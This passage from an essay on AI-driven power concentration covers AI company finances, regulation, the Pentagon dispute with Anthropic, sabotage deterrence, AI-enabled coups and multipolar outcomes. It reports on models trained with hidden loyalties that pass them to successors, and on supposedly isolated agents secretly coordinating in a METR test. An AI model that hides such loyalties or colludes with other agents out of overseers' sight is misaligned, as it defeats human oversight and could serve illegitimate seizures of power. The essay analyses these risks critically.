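Much of the remaining money goes to suppliers. Computing and infrastructure took 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The company has also promised to buy more computing over the coming years. The published totals for these commitments differ, from $417 billion to nearly $900 billion, partly because some of the agreements are conditional. Many of the payments are due even if customer demand falls short.

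OpenAI's finances are less clear because it hasn't yet listed its shares. In October 2026 an unnamed source told Reuters that the company's annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and should rise to $70 billion by the end of the year. Axios, also citing unnamed sources, had put the figure at nearly $70 billion in late September. Annualised revenue is a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year, so the choice of period can change the figure a lot when sales grow this fast.

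Nvidia's profits show that it has a strong position now, but not how long it will last. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration alone does not reliably measure market power, since efficient firms also win large market shares. Nvidia's 56% profit margin is better evidence of it. But such margins attract competitors, and AI developers and cloud companies are trying to get chips from other sources. Nvidia also depends on scarce suppliers. Its purchase commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of agreements to buy memory.

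### What sales and share prices leave out

World output is roughly $100 trillion a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $81 billion at the end of October 2026, or about 0.08% of that. Adding OpenAI brings the total to around 0.15%. These percentages overstate the companies' share, because world output counts only the value each business adds, while their revenue includes money they pass on to suppliers.

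Small size alone doesn't rule out dominance when a company is growing as fast as Anthropic. To receive half of the world's income, Anthropic would have to grow more than 600-fold. Its revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, and at that rate it would get there in a little over four years. This doesn't make it likely, because growth had already slowed from 145% in the previous quarter while the company was still tiny compared with the world economy.

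A company's sales don't show what share of the value it captures, because they leave out what its customers gain. A company with $81 billion in sales could have done work worth $90 billion and collected most of that value, or work worth $8 trillion and collected 1%. Nobody adds up the customers' gains, which appear as lower prices, higher profits or saved time.

Share prices are even harder to interpret. Valuations of Anthropic in news reports range from $1 trillion to over $2 trillion, but they refer to different dates and count shares differently. For example, a fully diluted valuation includes stock options and other shares that the company has promised but not yet issued.

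| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of existing shares | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November, first close | $97.17 | $1.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| 25 November, low | $73.85 | about $1.0 trillion | about $1.3 trillion |
| 3 December, record high | $122.18 | $1.6 trillion | about $2.2 trillion |

Khaleej Times gives the figures for the offer price, The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) gives those for the first close, and CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives the later prices. The approximate values are calculated from the change in share price. Before the IPO, some investors had expected a valuation of $2 trillion, but their estimates later fell to as low as $1.1 trillion.

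Anthropic's share price rose by 65% in the eight days after its low. The company's ability to keep the value it creates is unlikely to have improved nearly that much in that time. A share price reflects interest rates, the mood of the market, guesses about profits many years ahead and the cash a company already holds. Anthropic's cash was about a sixth of its fully diluted value at the offer price.

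Nordhaus considered a similar puzzle in the dot-com boom, when "new economy" firms gained about $6 trillion in value between 1995 and 2000. He calculated that faster productivity growth could justify this rise if the firms kept 90% of the resulting gains, about forty times the share innovators had historically kept. Share prices fell heavily after 2000, although the internet became as useful as its supporters had hoped.

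Investors don't seem to be betting on one company taking over the economy either. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030 to justify its earlier valuation of $965 billion. That revenue would be less than half a percent of world output today. A company that captured half of the world's income would receive $50 trillion a year. At ten times annual income, it would be worth $500 trillion, so a 1% chance of becoming that company would be worth $5 trillion. Anthropic was worth less than a third of that at its flotation. Investors may think the chance is far below 1%, or they may doubt that a government would let them keep the money.

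### Many firms, few owners

Competition splits sales among AI companies, but the same investors can own shares in all of them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns nearly 10% of Anthropic and Amazon owns close to 11%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Both also sell Anthropic computing power, and Google competes with it. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic planned to sell another $26 billion of shares privately to investors including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Microsoft is also a major investor in OpenAI. A shareholder in both Anthropic and OpenAI has less to gain from a price war between them than a shareholder in only one.

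The people who own most of a company's shares don't necessarily control it, though. Anthropic's seven founders together own only about 10% of the company but hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Alphabet's and Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. If Anthropic became hugely profitable, most of the money would go to people who have little say in what it does.

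Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that if AI and robots can replace workers completely, almost all income will go to the owners of capital. Most people today live mainly on wages, which can't become as unequal as wealth because nobody can do more than one person's work. Without that limit, they conclude, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were richest when workers were replaced, or to their heirs.

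This argument holds even without a dominant company. Imagine 100 equal AI firms that compete so hard that none earns more than the normal return on its investment. If 1% of the population owns all the shares, that 1% still gets all the income from capital. The gap also grows if rich people save more. Suppose capital returns 10% a year, and one family reinvests 80% of its return while another reinvests 20%. If they start with equal wealth, the first family will be about 17 times as rich as the second after 50 years.

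Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, was sceptical, replying in *AI and the Human Condition* (2026) that a world in which AI could do everything would be very good for everybody, and that people would still want things from other people. His point about human work repeats the scarce-complements argument. If an important share of spending goes to nurses, teachers and musicians because they are human, wages will keep a share of income however capable the machines become.

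But people can keep their jobs and still lose income. In Imas and colleagues' example, all 14 human workers stay employed when AI that matches the average person arrives, but specialists' pay falls by 30% and coordinators' pay by 46%. Cheaper goods would make up for some of this loss, but the owners of capital would benefit from them too.

Wider ownership would also weaken Trammell and Patel's conclusion. Since Anthropic went public, ordinary savers have been able to buy its shares, and pension funds can buy them for their members. That helps people with savings, but people without any would depend on their governments to tax and redistribute income if their work were no longer worth much to employers.

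## Political resistance, and politics as a route to concentration

Even a company rich enough to buy every industry would need governments to allow it. In August 2026, a rumour that Dario Amodei had said Anthropic might become the world's only private company started a public argument about what AI companies intend and whether regulation would restrain or entrench them.

### The dispute between Baker and Amodei

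The investor Gavin Baker repeated the rumour on the All-In podcast on 14 August. He attributed it to "multiple people I trust", according to Benzinga's *CEO Dario Amodei Pushes Back on Criticism From Critics*, but he named none of them and didn't claim to have heard the remark himself.

Sholto Douglas of Anthropic called the story "completely false". Sasha de Marigny, who runs the company's communications, called it "complete and utter nonsense", according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Baker thanked Douglas for setting the record straight, but added that several serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the story and believed it. Amodei then wrote two long posts that neither confirmed nor denied it, as David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, pointed out in a post that appears in The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s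 Dario Amodei defends AI warnings*. The remark therefore remains hearsay. The denials are some evidence against it, but Douglas and de Marigny can't know everything Amodei has said in private. Even if he did say it, an executive's boast is poor evidence that what he described could happen.

Baker's account also leaves governments in place. He described a future with only Anthropic and the world's governments in it, according to the Chinese report *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应* (瓦砾村夫, 2026). Anthropic wouldn't be a singleton in that future if governments could still overrule it. Baker said he probably wouldn't bet on Anthropic getting that far, and that a few months earlier he had seen nationalisation as the main risk to the company.

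Baker argued that dangerous AI could either be regulated, which would concentrate it in the hands of a few chosen companies and politicians, or be distributed widely. Amodei called this a false choice because rules can slow the leaders and spare everyone else. California's SB 53, a law on the safety of advanced AI that Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. Anthropic also wants the government to test the most advanced models more strictly than others, which would help challengers to catch up.

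Amodei added that AI tends to concentrate power whether or not anyone regulates it. He cited the scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers train them with more compute. He thinks open-weight models help a little but mostly shift power to whoever has the most chips. Sacks replied that a regulator would create long queues for approval and handicap the United States against China. Kahn sided with Amodei, noting that San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000.

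Both sides are partly right. If complying with a law costs $10 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company earning $100 million, but only about 0.01% of Anthropic's annualised $81 billion. Exempting companies with revenue below $500 million would remove the smaller company's burden, but a company earning $600 million would still pay 1.7% of its revenue, more than a hundred times Anthropic's share. Exemptions like this protect start-ups better than they protect the larger challengers that might overtake the leader.

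Both men also have money at stake. Amodei runs one of the companies the rules would cover, and Baker was an early investor in SpaceX, which competes with that company.

### What a state can do to a company

A company's ownership of its data centres depends on courts and police it doesn't control, so the state where it operates has several ways to stop it from taking everything.

| Instrument | How it limits a dominant company | Main weakness |
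|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The company needs permission to release a model or enter a trade such as medicine | Officials may favour companies they already know |
| Taxation | The state takes some of the profit that would pay for more growth | Companies can deduct investment or move profits abroad |
| Antitrust | Courts block mergers, ban exclusive contracts or split the company up | Cases take years |
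| Procurement | The state stops buying and tells its contractors to do the same | The company may not need the state's business |
| Compulsory access | The company has to share its technology or serve rivals on fair terms | Rivals still need enough compute to use it |
| Nationalisation | The state becomes the owner | The state acquires the company's power |
| Control of land, electricity and chips | The state refuses sites, grid connections or export licences | Existing data centres keep running |

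Taxation directly slows a company's growth. A company that earns a 100% return each year and reinvests all of it will be 1,024 times as large after ten years. If the state takes 21% of the profit, the American federal rate, it will be about 340 times as large, and at a rate of 50% only 58 times. However, American law lets companies deduct most spending on equipment immediately, so a company that spends all its profit on chips may owe very little while it is growing.

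Antitrust is slow. The American government sued Google over search in October 2020, and the judge didn't choose the remedies until September 2025. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share some search data with competitors, a mild form of forced sharing. AT&T accepted a stronger form in 1956, when it settled an antitrust suit by agreeing to license its existing patents, mostly free of charge. An equivalent order might require an AI company to hand over a model's weights.

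Nationalisation can be very fast, but courts can undo it. In 1952 President Truman seized the American steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, because Congress hadn't authorised the seizure.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

The clearest test of procurement in 2026 was a dispute over how the American military could use Claude. Amodei worried that the Pentagon might use it for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones, and he refused to give up Anthropic's contractual limits. In March the government declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The label lets the Pentagon bar its contractors from using a supplier's products.

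Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the two laws define the risk differently. One covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system. In August a federal court in California threw out the designation under that law and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. The other law covers manipulation by "any person", and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under it by two votes to one.

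According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the court's majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the company's motives didn't matter. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would refuse one the Pentagon considered necessary.

Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to the request, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

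The Pentagon constrained Anthropic, but only as a supplier of military work. The ruling doesn't stop other federal agencies from using Claude, and contractors have to remove it only when a Pentagon official tells them to in writing. Anthropic's total sales kept growing quickly, but a company that depended on military contracts would have been hurt much more.

The Pentagon wanted to remove the limits that Anthropic had placed on it, not to reduce Anthropic's market share. A state can therefore use its power over a company to remove one of the few restraints on the state itself.

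### Investigations, promises and permits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American law on both consumer protection and competition. In autumn 2026 it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. This investigation concerns harm to consumers, whereas an FTC inquiry in 2024 examined competition, particularly the large cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The FTC hasn't announced any violation, so the main effects of the new investigation so far have been legal fees and lost time for the companies. It might eventually make careless behaviour expensive, but it would do little to restrain a monopolist that was careful.

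The White House accord of September 2026 has even less legal force. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) promised to adopt internal controls and submit to outside audits. The commitments are voluntary, and the executive order that Trump signed the same day imposes no obligations on private parties, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These deadlines hadn't passed by early December, so it was not yet clear whether the accord could constrain anyone. And because the accord concerns safety, a company could meet every commitment and still take over its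 competitors' markets.

Informal licensing has had more effect. In June the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which limited Anthropic's choice of customers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would create a more formal system. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

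The bills may have better prospects after the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But Trump dislikes anything that might slow the industry, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone is present. Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to join them.

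The European Union already has a stronger law. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, test them, order developers to reduce risks, and withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $2.4 billion for a company with a turnover of $81 billion. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025, but most leading developers signed it, so the law probably influenced their safety procedures before the Commission could fine anyone. It is too early to tell whether the Commission would exclude a leading model, which would also hurt European customers.

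A pause on data-centre grid approvals in Texas tested the state's control over electricity. A pause like this delays companies waiting for a connection, though they could instead build in another state or generate their own power. It doesn't restrict a developer whose data centres are already running, so it might protect a leader from competitors who need to expand.

By the end of 2026, governments had taken away one company's military business and briefly restricted its foreign sales. Nobody had broken up a leading AI developer or taken one over. But no developer was close to controlling the economy, so these cases are better evidence of which powers governments are willing to use than of how they would respond to a real attempt at dominance.

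### Export controls and alliances

A country has much weaker tools against a foreign company or government. It can't tax or nationalise an AI developer outside its territory, but it may be able to block sales of what the developer needs. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China for this reason. The restrictions depend on allies, since the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea supply many of the machines and parts used to make the chips.

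Chinese models are still only months behind American ones, so export controls have not kept China out of the competition. Some restricted chips also reach China. According to Lau and colleagues, Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply them. RAND's simulations suggest that denying a rival hardware also does little once the rival's technology is already improving itself.

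Controls can also weaken the alliance that enforces them. Kahn reports that the restriction on Fable 5 prompted the British government to study how losing access to American models would hurt the country. Britain says it is reducing its dependence with a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £500 million fund for its own AI industry. These sums are tiny compared with what American companies spend, but if many allies did the same, the United States would find it harder to remain the sole leader in AI.

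### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a much more forceful response in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state whose rival is close to superintelligence has two reasons to be afraid. The rival might use the system to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone.

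Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a state threatened by a rival's AI project to sabotage it before it succeeds. The state could begin with spying, move on to covert cyberattacks that ruin training runs, and then openly attack power stations or data centres, with missiles as a last resort. If every government expects this response, none has much to gain from trying to dominate. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. They think this situation already exists to some extent, because data centres are so vulnerable. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments make clear how they would respond, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections.

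The proposal depends on noticing the rival's attempt in time. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Methods for assessing its capabilities are also often wrong, and a breakthrough in algorithms might not require new buildings that satellites could detect. Suppose spies have a 20% chance of discovering a secret project each month. They would have a 99.5% chance of finding it within two years, but only a 49% chance within three months. The threat is therefore weakest against a fast intelligence explosion, when it is most needed.

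False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose one large AI project in twenty is a bid for dominance, and intelligence agencies raise the alarm over 90% of those projects but also over 10% of the ordinary ones. Only about a third of their alarms would be correct, so a state that acted on every alarm would mostly be attacking ordinary research.

An attack on a nuclear power's data centres could also start a war. Defenders of the proposal can reply that covert sabotage needn't escalate, and point out that no war followed when the computer worm Stuxnet destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and it later rebuilt and expanded its programme. Sabotage may likewise only delay an AI project, because the researchers would still have their ideas and probably copies of their work. A project with a six-month lead would still be four months ahead after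 a two-month delay.

Rendall and colleagues worry about the opposite danger, that the leader in AI will frighten others into striking first. Some analysts think advanced AI could find a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat either attempt. But governments that feared losing their nuclear deterrent might become quicker to launch in a crisis, even if that fear was mistaken.

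The threat of sabotage is probably most useful in its milder forms, such as spying and the possibility of covert interference, which could make it harder for a government to race ahead in secret. The threat is not a reliable safeguard against a singleton, because it requires good information and leaders who would risk a war while the danger was still uncertain.

### Why a race might defeat itself

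Some people argue that a democracy should race to superintelligence because the winner will dominate. In 2024 a commission that advises the American Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop general AI before China does. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reply in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind such a race are reasons not to start one.

They start by accepting that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack before the winner finishes, so racing makes war more likely. A system powerful enough to defeat every other country would also be extremely dangerous if its developers lost control of it, and racing leaves them less time to make it safe. If they do keep control, whoever directs the system will have far more power than courts and elected representatives,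 and may no longer be answerable to them. All three dangers grow as the military advantage becomes more decisive.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two governments face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does too. This table uses invented numbers to show how good each result is for country A.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3 | 0 |
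| A races | 2 | 1 |

A should hold back if it expects B to do the same, since 3 is better than 2, and race if it expects B to race. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice whenever A thinks B is more than 50% likely to hold back. Inspections or other evidence of restraint could therefore change what both countries do.

The main question is whether winning alone is worse than joint restraint. If A's leaders think they could win without a war and keep control of the system, they might value winning alone at 4 instead of 2. Racing is then better for A whatever B does, and the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which trust alone doesn't help. Leaders are likely to prefer winning alone if they already have a large lead or think their own researchers are unusually careful.

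The argument is also weaker against ordinary competition. If AI brings a country large but limited military and economic gains, its rivals have less reason to start a war over them, and the country has normal reasons to want them. Katzke and Futerman have a good case against racing for world domination, but governments can end up in a similar race while pursuing smaller goals. Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which suggests there may still be time for an agreement. Enforcing it would require some common authority, and a strong enough one could itself become a singleton.

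### How politics can help the leader

All this assumes that governments act in time and want to keep power divided. Both assumptions are doubtful.

The government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, and the case was still in court in early December. A new model normally takes the lead about every seven weeks, so the lead would change five or six times in those nine months. Legislation takes longer still. If the burst of progress that Davidson and Houlden expect from automated research lasted two years at three times the recent pace, a law that took those two years to pass would apply to systems six years of progress, at the recent pace, beyond those it was written for.

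Companies can also influence the rules. Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, using fear of AI to win regulation that only it can easily comply with. Other companies have lobbied for weaker rules. The Spanish technology site Xataka reports that most leading AI companies, though not Anthropic, signed an open letter from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, asking the government not to restrict advanced models severely. The White House accord that companies later signed contains voluntary promises and no new regulation.

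Politicians also influence AI companies. When Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, Trump lobbied the board directly, and it reinstated Huang 11 days after he left. A president who helps decide who runs the main supplier of AI chips has unusual influence over the industry.

The state might go further and take over the leading project, either openly through nationalisation or gradually through security rules and exclusive contracts. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that Trump put his Director of National Intelligence in charge of the government's AI task force, which suggests that the White House sees AI partly as a security matter. Bolt (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*, reports that Amodei has said he is uncomfortable with private companies building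 AI, but that he would prefer some form of joint governance to control by the government alone.

A government takeover would remove the danger of one company dominating the country, but it would also give the best AI to an organisation that already has an army and the power to tax. To become a singleton, that government would have to overcome only its foreign rivals and the people at home who could stop it, whereas a company would still have to overcome the state.

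### Rulers who need fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) why the people at home might lose that ability. Even dictators have always needed soldiers to shoot, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and those people sometimes refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, for example, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. If AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, the ruler no longer needs their cooperation.

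AI can make a coup much easier even if it replaces only some of the people whose cooperation the coup needs. Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, and each has an 80% chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If obedient machines replace seven of them, the chance that the remaining three all obey is 0.8³, or about 51%. Real commanders don't decide independently, since each watches what the others do, but having fewer people to persuade would still make a coup easier.

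Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three main dangers:

- Leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves. A head of state might insist that military robots obey the president under all circumstances, including when an order is illegal.
- Someone could build in a secret loyalty. A few people at an AI company, or a foreign spy, might train a system to serve them while it appeared to behave normally. If that system then helped to design its successors, it might pass the loyalty on.
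- A small group could have sole access to the most capable systems. It would have the equivalent of a huge staff of expert strategists, hackers and weapons designers, while its opponents had nothing comparable.

These dangers come from company executives as well as politicians. An AI company now needs thousands of employees, who can object, resign or warn the public. If it automated its research, its chief executive could run it with far fewer. But to seize power, an executive would have to build an armed force from nothing or secretly gain control of an existing one. Politicians seem to have an easier route, because a head of state already commands an armed force and can present each step towards personal rule as an emergency measure.

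The same technology could make coups harder. Soldiers in a human army each decide for themselves whether to obey an order, but a million copies of one model will tend to make the same decision. If the developer successfully trains the model to refuse illegal orders, every copy will refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that outside experts check them for secret loyalties, and that no single person control the most capable ones.

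Anthropic lost contracts in its dispute with the Pentagon, and the appeals court accepted that a model trained to refuse some tasks could count as a supply chain risk. The case was about Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons, and the judges didn't consider a model that refuses to take part in a coup. Still, a supplier that builds in any refusal now has reason to worry that the Pentagon will stop buying from it, and a less scrupulous supplier could replace it. But there are good arguments against letting a private company decide what an elected government's army may do. A legislature could settle the matter by writing the refusals into law, so that neither the company nor the president could change them alone.

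No one has carried out an AI-enabled coup, and today's armies can't function without people. Opponents of a coup would probably have some AI too, unless one group had sole access to the best systems. The danger would grow gradually as security services automated their work, and governments could limit it by deciding in advance which jobs must stay with people.

### When politics disperses power and when it gathers it

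In 2026 the executive branch acted fastest. The Trump administration restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and blacklisted Anthropic without waiting for a new law. The courts took months to review the blacklisting, and Congress hadn't yet passed any of the three bills. If AI progress speeds up, governments may have to rely on whichever officials can act fastest, but giving those officials more power makes it easier for them to keep it.

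Political action is most likely to disperse power when it comes before any one developer has a large lead, and when several institutions can each say no. A licensing system could disperse power if its rules were public, stricter for the most advanced developers, and open to legal challenge. Amodei's comparison with courts is persuasive here, because a weak company can sometimes defeat a strong government in court, as Anthropic did in California. It also helps if the state buys AI from several suppliers, and if other countries can build or buy systems that are nearly as good.

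Politics is more likely to concentrate power when leaders believe they are in a race and must not delay. They have a reason to combine the best projects, keep the results secret from legislators and allies, and remove people or models that might refuse orders. The same licensing system would help them if the president could grant and withdraw licences at will, because every AI company would then need the president's approval to stay in business.

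## What a world of many advanced AIs would look like, and whether it would last

A world with many advanced AIs could resemble today's economy, with machines doing most of the work inside rival firms and states. It could also be a standoff between a few superintelligent systems. Both worlds would have several competing powers, but people might fare very differently in them.

### Superintelligence as a set of services

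In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services, each of which does a limited task, such as translating a document, and then stops. Most early writing on superintelligence had instead described one machine with goals of its own that acts in the world and rewrites itself. Drexler argues that a system can have vast knowledge without having plans for the future. An excellent translator, for example, might need to know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology, but would use it only to turn one text into another.

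One of the services would be developing new services. If a customer needed something that didn't exist yet, development systems would work out what the customer wanted, then build and test it. Together, the services could eventually do anything a general AI could, even though no single service could do all of it.

An intelligence explosion could still happen in this world. Many separate AI tools would speed up AI research, some working on training methods and others on chip design, without any of them rewriting itself. Drexler thinks self-rewriting agents would be harder to build and would offer customers little that services couldn't. He also expects very capable security services to exist before such agents do, and thinks these services could keep the agents under control.

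Drexler's model doesn't guarantee many owners, though, since one company could own every service on offer. He considers automated research compatible with both strong and weak centralisation, but he gives a reason to expect strong centralisation. A company with a huge fleet of self-driving cars can train its next system on every journey the cars make, which he thinks can be a decisive advantage.

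He expected broad abilities to come mainly from combining narrower systems, but developers now train one general model and adapt it to translation, programming or tax advice. Separate services may therefore all run on the same model.

### A patchwork of specialists

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that general AI might first appear as a network of agents, none of which is general. In their example, one agent takes a request for a financial report and asks a second to search for news and company filings. A third extracts the figures, a fourth writes code to analyse the trends, and the first combines the results. Together they can produce a report that none of them could produce alone.

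Shared communication standards let agents from different companies find one another and exchange work, so a network of them could grow without anyone planning it. There might be no clear date on which the network became a general AI. A better program for dividing up tasks could quickly make it much more capable, even if none of the agents changed. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems beyond any one member, in enough different fields to count as general. Some members might be people who do narrow jobs for agents that set the goals.

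The case for a patchwork of AIs is partly about cost. Suppose a company has a million invoices to sort. A top model charges 10 cents for each and gets 99.5% right, while a small specialised model charges 1 cent and gets 99% right. The small model saves $90,000 and makes 5,000 more mistakes, so it is the better choice unless a mistake costs more than $18. Mistakes in most office work probably cost less than a threshold like this, but mistakes in some medical work cost more.

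The other part of the case is about dispersed knowledge. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner can collect everything that millions of people know about their own circumstances, but that prices let people act on this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. Tomašev and colleagues similarly expect specialised agents to appear wherever someone has a need, even one that no large developer has noticed. However, this argument supports using AI in many places more than it supports having many different AIs, because a single general model could serve a million workplaces and learn the habits of each.

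One large model has several advantages over a group of specialists. Its developer can spread the training cost over every use. The model also doesn't have to explain tasks to other agents, which loses information. If each of five handoffs preserves everything important 95% of the time, only about 77% of tasks arrive intact. Large models have also improved quickly. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models had a time horizon of less than three hours on software tasks, whereas METR's later estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours. If one model can do more of the work alone, cost becomes the main reason to use specialists.

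### How many agents there are

A million customers running copies of one model might be using a million agents or one, depending on why we are counting. Two law firms on opposite sides of a case could both use Claude, and each copy would argue for its own client, so the copies are rivals as far as competition between the firms is concerned. But they have the same blind spots, and if training had given the model a hidden goal, both copies would have it.

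A formula from statistics shows how much this matters when the copies are supposed to check one another. If *n* copies each make a yes-or-no decision, and the correlation between any two decisions is *c*, the group is worth about as much as this number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

| Correlation between copies | What 1,000 copies are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 independent judges |
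| 0.01 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |

Even a modest correlation therefore removes most of the protection that comes from having many AIs. Models from different companies aren't fully independent either, because their developers use similar methods and train them on much of the same text.

Copies might also cooperate deliberately. METR's August 2026 report on the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found that hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages and worked together. This is good evidence that separate instances can coordinate, but it shows very little about a world order, because the agents came from one developer and were taking part in the same kind of test. Unlike agents working for hostile governments, they had no opposing owners or interests to overcome.

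In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom takes the idea of cooperating copies further, imagining groups that care only about a common goal, so that each member would sacrifice itself for the group, as a worker ant does. Such a group would be one power, however many members it had. To count the powers in a world of AIs, one would need to know which of them could and would refuse an order from the others.

### How many powers could become one

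Some people call a future with one ruling AI "AI monotheism" and a future with many "AI polytheism". A world could start with many advanced AIs and end with one, a possibility Bostrom discusses. The main routes are conquest, merger, a binding treaty and a convergence of values.

Several powers might be about equally strong after superintelligence arrives, but one of them might later discover a new weapon or a much better way to make machines. The discovery could give it enough of a lead to conquer the others.

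Mergers might be easier for AIs than for people, because copies that share a goal would avoid many of the coordination problems that limit the size of human organisations. Two AIs with different goals could also agree to build a successor that pursued both.

Advanced AIs would often have a good reason to make a deal instead of fighting. Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning a war against B, and the war would destroy half of their combined resources of 100. On average, A would end up with 30 and B with 20. If they divided the resources 60 to 40 instead, both would get twice as much. Fearon has explained why states sometimes fight anyway. Each side may hide its real strength to get better terms, and neither may be able to promise convincingly that it won't attack later. AIs that could inspect each other's code might solve both problems, though an AI might find a way to hide something important.

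A treaty needs someone to enforce it. In one story in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, leading countries threaten one another's AI projects until they sign a treaty. AIs enforce the treaty after proving that they will comply with it, and no country can then take over much of the others' territory. In another story, the nuclear powers combine their research in one closely inspected data centre and build a superintelligence that serves all their governments.

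The essay classes both stories as multipolar, but they look more like singletons if the AIs can overrule every country involved. Its forecast, which is one person's guess, gives 17% to one nation controlling the future, 25% to a multipolar outcome and 58% to an existential catastrophe. Much of the 25% might instead count as a singleton that several countries share.

Governments' values might also slowly converge without any agreement, if most of them took advice from a few similar models. But shared values don't always prevent conflict, since two countries that both want prosperity can still fight over the same oil field.

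### What would keep several powers in place

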